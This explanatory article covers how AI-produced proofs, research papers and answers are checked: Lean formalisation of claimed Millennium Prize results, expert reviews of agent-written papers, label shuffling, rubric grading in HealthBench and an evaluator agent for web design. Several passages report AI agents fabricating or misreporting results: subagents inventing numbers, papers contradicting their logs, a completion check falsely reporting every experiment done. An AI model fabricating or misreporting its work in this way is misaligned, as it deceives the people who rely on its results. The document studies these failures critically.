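When a model translates a written proof into Lean, the code is likely to depart from the written argument. The model usually revises the code until Lean's kernel accepts it, and no step compares the code with the written argument. If that argument contains an error, the model can finish only by departing from it. Translating the finished code back into English doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to compare the two arguments.

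This is a false pass for anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its intermediate results, though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

### The standing of the Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether three-dimensional motion that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) presents a proof that it can. A group with about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

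It also matters exactly which statement was proved. The official Navier-Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. In statements A and B, the fluid's motion stays smooth forever when no outside force acts on it. In C and D, the motion can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI proved C and D with such a force, so a fluid with no outside force might still flow smoothly forever. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* describes the published result as narrower than the original announcement.

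In October, Bastounis and colleagues reported that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an equation involving a function F, using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. Both break F into waves with frequency k:

1. Each derivative of F that the proof controls makes the bound on a wave smaller by a factor of about |k|.
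2. Each derivative of the solution makes it larger by the same factor, and solving the equation costs one more.
3. With m + 4 derivatives of F, the waves therefore shrink like |k|^(m + 1 − (m + 4)), which is |k|^−3. The Lean proof uses |k|^−4 and so needs an extra derivative.

The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, where such a sum is finite for any power steeper than |k|^−2, so the paper's count looks right on its face. F is also smooth, so the extra derivative always exists. This mismatch looks more like two ways of proving a similar result than an error, though only a close reading of the whole paper could confirm that. A second mismatch is more substantial, because the Lean version of a bound on the fluid's pressure includes an extra quantity and rests on a different argument.

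Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen, a prominent critic, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Since the kernel also accepted the Lean proof, the theorem looks secure as of December 2026, but the written proof needs the same review as any other.

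An apparently separate claim about Navier–Stokes followed in late November, together with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the Riemann proof, but that nobody outside the team had yet checked the new Navier–Stokes proof.

### Five physicists and a million lines of code

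On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound. Physicists use the theory's equations for three of the four fundamental forces, and proving it sound is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess it, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied.

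Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the researchers checked that the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem, and said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

This division of work is reasonable because, to find out what a Lean theorem claims, a reader needs only its statement and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. Nearly everything else in the roughly one million lines is proof, which the kernel checks. In the refund example, the reader needs to read the definition and the two-line statement. For a quantum field theory, the statement and definitions may be long and subtle, and the physicists had to judge whether the definitions capture what the people who set the problem had in mind. Like any evaluator, they could be wrong about that.

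The committee published the Lean code, so other specialists can repeat the comparison. It hadn't released the written proof when it gave its verdict. Until it does, outsiders can't check the written proof against the code, and will have to work out the method from the code.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. A release in August contained ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

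OpenAI released many of its results without a machine-checked proof in Lean. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says about 42% of the main results have one. If each of the 372 families of results has one main result, that is about 156. OpenAI has warned that the results without Lean proofs may contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about 50% of the results were released without full verification. That is less than the 58% without a Lean proof, perhaps because OpenAI counts some other checks as full verification.

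Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals less than 24 hours after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14, and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the revisions repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified assumptions and fixed an outdated citation. Fakti reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

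Those 17 manuscripts mean that at least 2.4% of the release needed correcting. At the end of November, the number of reported withdrawals was still three. Either most of the rest are sound or few people have read them closely. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, said that just going through the roughly 40 pages of abstracts was overwhelming. No outside group seems to have published a list of results it has confirmed, and in October the panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

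Mathematicians have given mixed verdicts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the citations of other people's work were better in the papers he looked at. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

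Lean can't check whether a result is relevant or new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* quotes Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explaining that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. The announcement would still have been wrong even if all ten solutions had been proved in Lean.

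### Why the failed problems matter

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Those failures hardly matter for a result with a faithful Lean proof, because the proof is just as valid whether the model solved one problem or 4,000.

Screening errors matter much more for the other results. Suppose the model solves 400 of the 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. If the screening accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts 360 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted proofs are wrong. The real share may be far lower, since the model may have reported failure on most of the problems it couldn't solve. A list of the failed problems, with the model's final answer to each, would help outsiders estimate that share.

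OpenAI could also have reduced the risk by waiting. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. An attempt to formalise the withdrawn argument would have failed at the sign error or forced the model to find a way around it. Either outcome would have given OpenAI a reason to recheck the manuscript.

### Checking proofs in ordinary language

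More than half of the main results still depend on somebody reading the proof. OpenAI had already seen how difficult that is in February 2026, when it tried the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert review". After feedback from experts, the company believed at least five of its ten attempts were probably right. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, one attempt that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

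The process had included exchanges between the internal model and ChatGPT, partly to verify the proofs. Both the company's researchers and a model therefore seem to have accepted the wrong proof. Ten problems are too few to estimate how often this happens.

A model's rejection can be just as hard to interpret. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October release, the model described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". It may have caught a real error or rejected a correct result. GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker than the model that produced the result, and such a general verdict gives an expert nothing specific to check.

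Asking a reviewer, human or model, to identify the first step that doesn't follow and explain why is more useful. In the cubic example, the objection would be that the factorisation fails at x = 0, which takes a few seconds to confirm. The sign error may have been nearly as easy to confirm once someone pointed it out. An expert loses a little time on a false alarm of this kind, while a genuine gap shows that the proof fails as written, even if the theorem is true.

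If the search finds no gap, the proof might still have one that this reviewer tends to miss, just as Codex found no error in hundreds of faulty AtCoder programs. The next step for an important result is to formalise it, preferably one lemma at a time, with each formal lemma matched to the written one. This is slower than letting a model find any proof that Lean accepts, but if a lemma can't be formalised as written, the mathematicians know which part of the written proof to recheck.

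## Research papers produced by AI agents

Lean's kernel can check every step of a proof, but no comparable tool exists for an empirical paper, whose conclusions also depend on the data, the choice of experiment, and what other researchers already knew.

Suppose an AI agent gets the shop's refund records and writes a paper claiming that a model can pick out fraudulent refund requests with 84% accuracy. (This paper and all its numbers are invented.) Anyone who relies on it accepts at least four claims:

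| Claim | How it could be false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The reported numbers follow from the code and data | The 84% comes from a different run | Rerun the code and trace each number to its source |
| The experiment answers the question asked | The records mark a request as fraudulent whenever a clerk refused it, so the model predicts refusals | An evaluator who knows the question |
| The finding survives other reasonable analyses | The accuracy disappears on next month's requests | Adversarial probing |
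| The contribution is new and worth having | A published method already does the same thing | An evaluator who knows the field |

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that other researchers had spent months on. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the findings or remember them from training. The papers' authors wrote out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and later reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

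The "Personas" question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's stable patterns of behaviour by treating them as positions in a space of traits and changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The "TabPFN" question was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The detector has to work without the right answers, and it should ignore harmless changes in the data.

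The two papers weren't chosen at random. The reviewers are also co-authors of the study, and its core team includes someone who worked on the TabPFN paper.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the agent framework OpenClaw, with $3,000 for model use, GPU time and full web access. Each had six days, including a one-day extension. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. People stepped in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers.

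The reviewers rejected both papers. Personas scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and TabPFN scored 1 ("strong reject").

### Faults that rerunning the code would not have shown

Rerunning the agents' code would presumably have reproduced their numbers. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the Personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected to other things:

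- The Personas agent picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful". When it expanded the set to ten, the results didn't hold.
- It measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait, after training the model on text typical of the trait. The model could score well by picking up the vocabulary and little else.
- It compared its changes to the weights with random directions, but not with the change that ordinary training on general instructions would produce.
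- The TabPFN agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen calls this "proof by example".
- It wrote its own version of a rival detector, although the original code was public. Beating a weak copy wouldn't mean much.
- As far as Nguyen could tell, its proposed detector was either identical to one published method or a fraction of another.

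The calculations could all be correct and the conclusions still wrong, as with the truncated replies in Otterson's experiment. The only fault a simple program could have caught was that both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. One pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that no better one exists. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the new experiment they needed. Their own AI reviewer never recommended accepting any draft, but both papers deserved rejection, so this doesn't show whether it would recognise a good paper.

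### What the GPT-5.6 Sol run added, and what two cases can support

To find out whether OpenClaw was the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for the writing. It found a dataset with real changes to test its detector on, while the Opus agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Otherwise the two agents failed in similar ways. Their experiments were too small to support a conclusion, and they contributed nothing new.

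The problems are therefore not limited to OpenClaw or to one company's model. But Kirgis and colleagues judged this run themselves and report no score for it from the original authors.

Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. At that rate, two papers would still both fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Even at a 77% success rate, both would fail about one time in twenty.

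The detailed reviews and logs are more informative than the count, because they show how the work failed. The reviews could still be biased, since the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already chosen their own approaches. Africa noted that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which is not necessarily a fault. The study also discloses that some of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement of AI is imminent. Bias seems unlikely to explain the worst objections, though, because a result that fails on ten traits does so regardless of who reviews it. Other experts can check this for Personas, but the TabPFN agent's paper was still unreleased when the study came out because the human paper behind it wasn't public.

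### An AI-written paper that reviewers accepted

An AI system did better in an earlier experiment. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with ideas, runs experiments and writes the papers. The company Sakana AI built it with university researchers. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

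One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The team withdrew the top-scoring paper, as agreed in advance, but the workshop organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), this paper tested a penalty meant to keep a sequence model's internal representations consistent over time. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that hadn't worked.

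The team selected the submissions by hand, picking the most promising outputs at every stage and checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code implemented the idea and ran without errors, and that the formatting was correct. Nobody edited the papers, but the team had done some of the checks in the table above before review.

The workshop also accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. Three ordinary submissions with a 70% chance each would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, so getting one of three accepted is not impressive.

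The team's own researchers later reviewed the three papers and judged one good enough for a workshop but none good enough for the main conference. They list incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common faults. In an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, Beel and colleagues (2025) found made-up numerical results in some of its manuscripts, but they did not review the workshop paper.

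Peer review was never designed to catch made-up numbers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. Reviewers are also inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

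Yamada and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer, which they describe as comparable to human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66% for papers from 2025, the same as for the human committees. But it was more lenient, accepting 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the committees, and rejecting 17% of the accepted ones, compared with 52%.

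An evaluator's false passes matter most when little of the work is good. If one AI-written paper in ten deserved acceptance, 15% of the Automated Reviewer's acceptances would be correct, compared with 24% of the human committees'.

### Automated judges compared with scientists

*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents replicate published AI papers, shows why people want to automate grading. Its rubrics typically have hundreds of items, and in early trials expert grading took tens of hours. *PaperBench* therefore uses a model as the judge, and a separate test measures how accurate such judges are.

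*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended rubric grading to research with no known answer. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to do. Nine agents attempted all 15, and GPT-6 Astra graded the resulting papers, code and logs.

None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity checks. In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, and in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records. Some of the agents' own checks were faulty too. Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to confirm that it had finished every experiment. It took the list of experiments from a script that omitted four of them, so the program reported 41 out of 41 complete.

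To test the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to review anonymised papers from three of the agents. They split the reviews into individual criticisms, then checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the judge agreed with it. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| What the scientists commented on | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed | Agreed, as a share of all |
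|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its stated goal | 41 | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 | 78% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 | 48% |

The judge did well where the scientists had written down their standard in advance, but missed about half of their comments on quality and impact. Even the 100% deserves some caution, because Lee and colleagues measured agreement only with the experts' criticisms. The study therefore can't show how often the judge faults good work.

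A different judge can also give a very different pass rate. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. Verdicts on novelty and overall quality may not be stable. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers read the same five AI-written papers and gave average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They disagreed most about a paper that one rated as needing minor revision and the other would have rejected or sent back for major changes.

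### Tracing each number to the right run

Checking whether the reported numbers follow from the code and data should be the easiest check to automate, but the obvious method, searching the agent's files for each number in its paper, works badly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Of those, 47 did appear in the agent's files, but as a different quantity. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another gave a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Searching for the value accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers.

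Their alternative is a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with those around it in the files. For an entropy of 0.8749 bits, it found the value 0.87487 under the name `half_chain_entropy_bits`. The program then repeats the search with slightly different numbers as decoys and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them.

Human labellers confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers the program certified. But the program certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a failure to certify is not evidence that a number is wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. On a subset of the data not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were traceable.

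It makes sense to have a program confirm as many of a paper's numbers as it can against the run the paper describes, then have a model sort the rest for a person to check. The confirmed numbers may still come from a bad experiment.

### Trying to break a finding

To test the claim that a finding holds under other reasonable analyses, a prober changes something that shouldn't affect the result, or removes something that should, and sees whether the result changes.

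**Changing the analysis choices.** Moving from five traits to ten was a check of this kind, and so was testing the TabPFN agent's detector on real changes in the data instead of artificial ones. The detector's chance of ranking a harmful change above a harmless one fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. The prober should choose the alternatives in advance and report them all. In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study summarised by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Little of the claimed improvement remained without that selection.

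Removing the supposed cause tests whether it produces the effect. If the effect remains, something else produces it. The Personas paper needed a model trained on general instructions with no particular trait. If that model's weights had shown the same structure, the structure would have come from training in general.

Asking a critic for a rival explanation is most useful when the critic also names an experiment that would tell the two explanations apart. The Personas agent reported that changing a model's weights controlled the model's traits better than adjusting its internal signals as it runs. A rival explanation was that the first method had simply had more training. After a harsh AI review, the agent gave both methods the same training budget, and its main claim no longer held.

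**Shuffling the labels.** This destroys any real connection between the data and the answers, so a sound method should do no better than chance. Here is how it would work on the invented fraud paper:

1. The agent has 200 refund requests, half of them fraudulent, with 5,000 recorded details about each. It keeps the 20 details that best separate fraud from honest requests across all 200.
2. It trains a model on 160 requests and tests it on the other 40, and repeats this five times so that it tests every request once. The model gets 84% right.
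3. A critic suggests a rival explanation. Among 5,000 details, some will match the labels by luck, and the agent used the labels of the test requests when it chose its 20.
4. A prober shuffles the "fraud" and "honest" labels among the requests and reruns everything, including the choice of the 20 details. Accuracy should now be about 50%.
5. Over 99 shuffles, the average accuracy is 83%, and 39 of them reach 84% or more.

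The p-value counts the real result along with the shuffled ones, so it is (39 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.40. The agent's method reaches about 84% accuracy whether or not there is anything to find. When the prober has the method choose the 20 details using only the training requests, accuracy on the real labels falls to 52%.

Rerunning the agent's code would have given 84% every time. Changing the analysis choices might not have exposed the leak either, because it remains whether the analysis keeps 10 details or 50, or uses a different type of model. The prober also has to shuffle the labels before any step that uses them. If the prober keeps the agent's 20 details and shuffles only afterwards, accuracy drops to about 50%, and the flawed finding appears to pass.

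Even a proper shuffle misses some leaks. Suppose one of the details is whether the shop later closed the customer's account, which it does after confirming a fraud. Shuffling breaks the connection between closed accounts and fraud along with all the others, so accuracy falls to 50% and nothing looks wrong. Removing that detail and rerunning the analysis would expose the problem, but somebody has to notice that the shop couldn't have known it when the refund request came in.

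## Medical answers and application design graded by rubric

A prober can check whether a fraud detector works by shuffling the labels, but no similar experiment shows whether a medical explanation is clear or a web page looks generic. Both kinds of work also have many acceptable versions, so a test against a single right answer would reject most of the good ones. Developers therefore use rubrics, which experts write once and a model can apply thousands of times. The score depends on the expert's judgement of what matters and the model's judgement of whether the work has it, and either can be wrong.

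### From physicians' judgement to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a similar Chinese-language benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, which have 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and one that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.

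A model reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion, one at a time. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points. Here is an example for a patient who forgot yesterday's warfarin tablet. The last criterion comes from HealthBench, and the other three are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call the clinic that manages the dose | +5 | Met | Met |
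| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +6 | – | Met |
| Asks when the missed dose was due | +4 | – | Met |
| Recommends a double dose after a missed one | −8 | – | Met |
| **Score** | | 5/15 = 33% | 7/15 = 47% |

Answer B gives the patient dangerous advice and still scores higher than answer A, which is brief but safe. The grader applied the rubric correctly, but B's other advice earned more points than the penalty took away. Even the largest penalty allowed, 10 points, would only bring B down to A's level. One solution is to make some criteria pass/fail, so that an answer recommending a double dose fails whatever else it contains.

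Averages can hide the same problem. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% on accuracy but only 21.6% on completeness, so omissions accounted for much of the loss. But where a physician's rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made that claim. Anyone deciding whether to trust these summaries needs to see that figure separately from the overall score.

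### How well the grader agrees with physicians

HealthBench includes 60,896 physician verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, so researchers can check the model grader against them. The usual measure is macro-F1. The F1 score for "met" is high if physicians agree with most of the grader's "met" verdicts and the grader also identifies most of the criteria physicians marked as met. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would match 77% of their verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

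On a sample of 3,000 graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 between one physician and another. Physicians often disagree, which lowers the second figure and limits how high the first can go, so the comparison doesn't show that the model grades as well as a physician.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases have exactly two physicians, so the limit is easy to estimate:

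1. In 1,000 cases, the two physicians agree on 775 and split on 225.
2. On a split, whatever the grader says matches one physician and contradicts the other.
3. A grader that always gives the shared verdict when there is one therefore matches 1,550 + 225 = 1,775 of the 2,000 verdicts, or 89%.

The same figures give a macro-F1 of 0.68 for two physicians, as measured, and at most about 0.86 for the ideal grader. GPT-4.1 scores 0.71, only slightly above the physicians' score and well below the ideal grader's maximum. Borgohain and Mariathas think its score mainly reflects the physicians' disagreement, but this calculation suggests that GPT-4.1 also makes a fair number of mistakes of its own. Its error rate on cases where the physicians agreed would be more informative.

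The verdicts also cover only 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses in many conversations. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, these made up 15% of the criteria the grader applied. Physicians wrote the other 85% for individual conversations, and agreement on those could be higher or lower.

Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, since removing the votes of seven unusual raters lowered the rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference, at 13.4%. Adding the missing information to the case descriptions therefore seems worthwhile, although these types of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation remains unexplained,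 much like the disagreement among maintainers over which patches to merge.

### What a hundred labels can correct

Researchers can correct an evaluator's errors on average if experts have labelled a sample. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the pages cited in Google's overviews supported the statements, and it found support for 47.1% of 12,175 statements. People then judged 100 statements. The classifier accepted 51 of the 67 they considered supported and 3 of the other 33.

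The correction from medical screening gives (0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091), or 56.7%. The 95% range for the uncorrected figure was narrow, at 46% to 48%, but centred on the wrong value. The corrected range is 45% to 69%, and nearly all of that width comes from the small number of labels. Checking more statements with the same classifier wouldn't narrow it much, but another few hundred labels would.

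The corrected figure still measures only what the classifier tested. How well the citations supported an overview was unrelated to its accuracy under the physicians' rubrics, so a citation check can't replace a medical one.

### Criteria that are wrong, vague or bundled

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, has 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations in which clinicians ask the questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, compared the criteria with clinical guidelines. Of the 985 criteria about medicine, 881 (89%) had support in a guideline and 28 contradicted one. For the rest, the guideline didn't address the point or reported no consensus. A language model did most of the comparison, and a physician may have had a good reason to depart from a guideline. Still, some of the 28 may well reward bad advice, and a grader that applied them perfectly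 would reward it too.

Vague criteria are harder to count. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five models look for faults in the same rubrics. One model flagged 40.7% of the criteria as subjective, but only 16.4% were flagged by a majority of the five. The models rarely agreed on which criteria were faulty, so neither figure is a reliable error rate.

The evidence on bundled criteria is better because Dixit and Hosseini measured their effect. Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning "at least one of" three warning signs. An answer that mentions one sign gets all 6 points, but it would get only 2 if the rubric split the criterion into three worth 2 points each. If the criterion instead required "all of the following", an answer that mentions two signs would get nothing, but it would get 4 points after the split.

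The researchers split the bundles and regraded the same answers. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points in conversations with "at least one of" bundles and rose by 19 in those with "all of" bundles. Across the whole benchmark, splitting both types lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. Bundling therefore matters more when judging whether an answer is good enough than when choosing between models. The "at least one of" rule isn't necessarily wrong, since a physician may think that one warning sign is enough.

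Vague criteria also lead model judges to report too many faults. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), model judges labelled generated code comments as too generic, or as lacking detail, much more often than human experts did. The judges were more reliable on explicit errors visible in the text. "Gives the phone number of the clinic" is therefore a safer criterion than "is sufficiently specific".

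### Anthropic's evaluator for application design

In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of a *harness*, the software that runs AI agents and passes work between them, for designing web pages and building applications. The developer was Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*. He replaced the question "is this design good?" with four criteria:

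- Design quality: do the colours, typography, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own identity?
- Originality: does the page show deliberate choices, or does it rely on templates and typical AI patterns such as purple gradients over white cards?
- Craft: are the spacing, contrast and other technical basics right?
- Functionality: can people understand the page and complete their tasks without guessing?

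Rajasekaran gave more weight to the first two criteria because Claude already did well on the others. One agent designed the page and another evaluated it. The evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, to navigate the live page and take screenshots. It then scored the page on each criterion and wrote a critique. The first agent then revised the page, usually 5 to 15 times in a run.

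For whole applications, he added a planner that turned a short request into a specification. Before each stage of work, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. One stage, on a game level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would, and checked the server and the database. It scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a low score on any one failed the stage. Unlike HealthBench's sum, this rule doesn't let good visual design make up for poor functionality.

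The evaluator was too lenient at first. It found real problems, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious features. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions to correct them. After several rounds he found its grading reasonable, though it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. For page designs, he had also given it examples with detailed scores. These steps calibrated the evaluator against a single expert, Rajasekaran himself. He doesn't report how often it agreed with him, or whether he tried it on work he hadn't used for tuning.

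He compared the harness with a single agent by asking each for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The times and costs below come from Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design*.

| Set-up | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to input |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | A playable game with rough physics and a wall he couldn't jump past |

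*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* lists some of the evaluator's findings. A rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging, and a request to reorder animation frames failed because the server parsed "reorder" as a frame number. A developer could fix either bug without further investigation.

This is a developer's account of a few runs. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the harness also had a planner, a more ambitious specification and 22 times the budget. It would have been fairer to run the single agent 22 times and compare the best result.

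Rajasekaran later removed parts of the harness one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.6. He dropped the separate stages and moved the evaluation to the end. In a run that built a browser-based music studio for $124, the evaluator reported that audio clips couldn't be moved and that the recording button changed state without recording anything. He found that the evaluator had become unnecessary on easier tasks. An evaluator seems worth using mainly when the model can't do the task reliably alone.

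### Order, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues described several biases of model judges in 2023, including a preference for long answers and for answers in a particular position. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models favoured text they had written themselves. The effect of position persists in newer measurements, but the evidence on length and self-preference is less clear.

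In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 26 judges to pick the correct program from a pair without running the code. Swapping the order changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second program, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was least affected. An easy precaution is to ask again with the order reversed and call the pair a tie if the judge picks a different program. Scoring each program separately removes the order effect, but it gave about half of the pairs equal scores.

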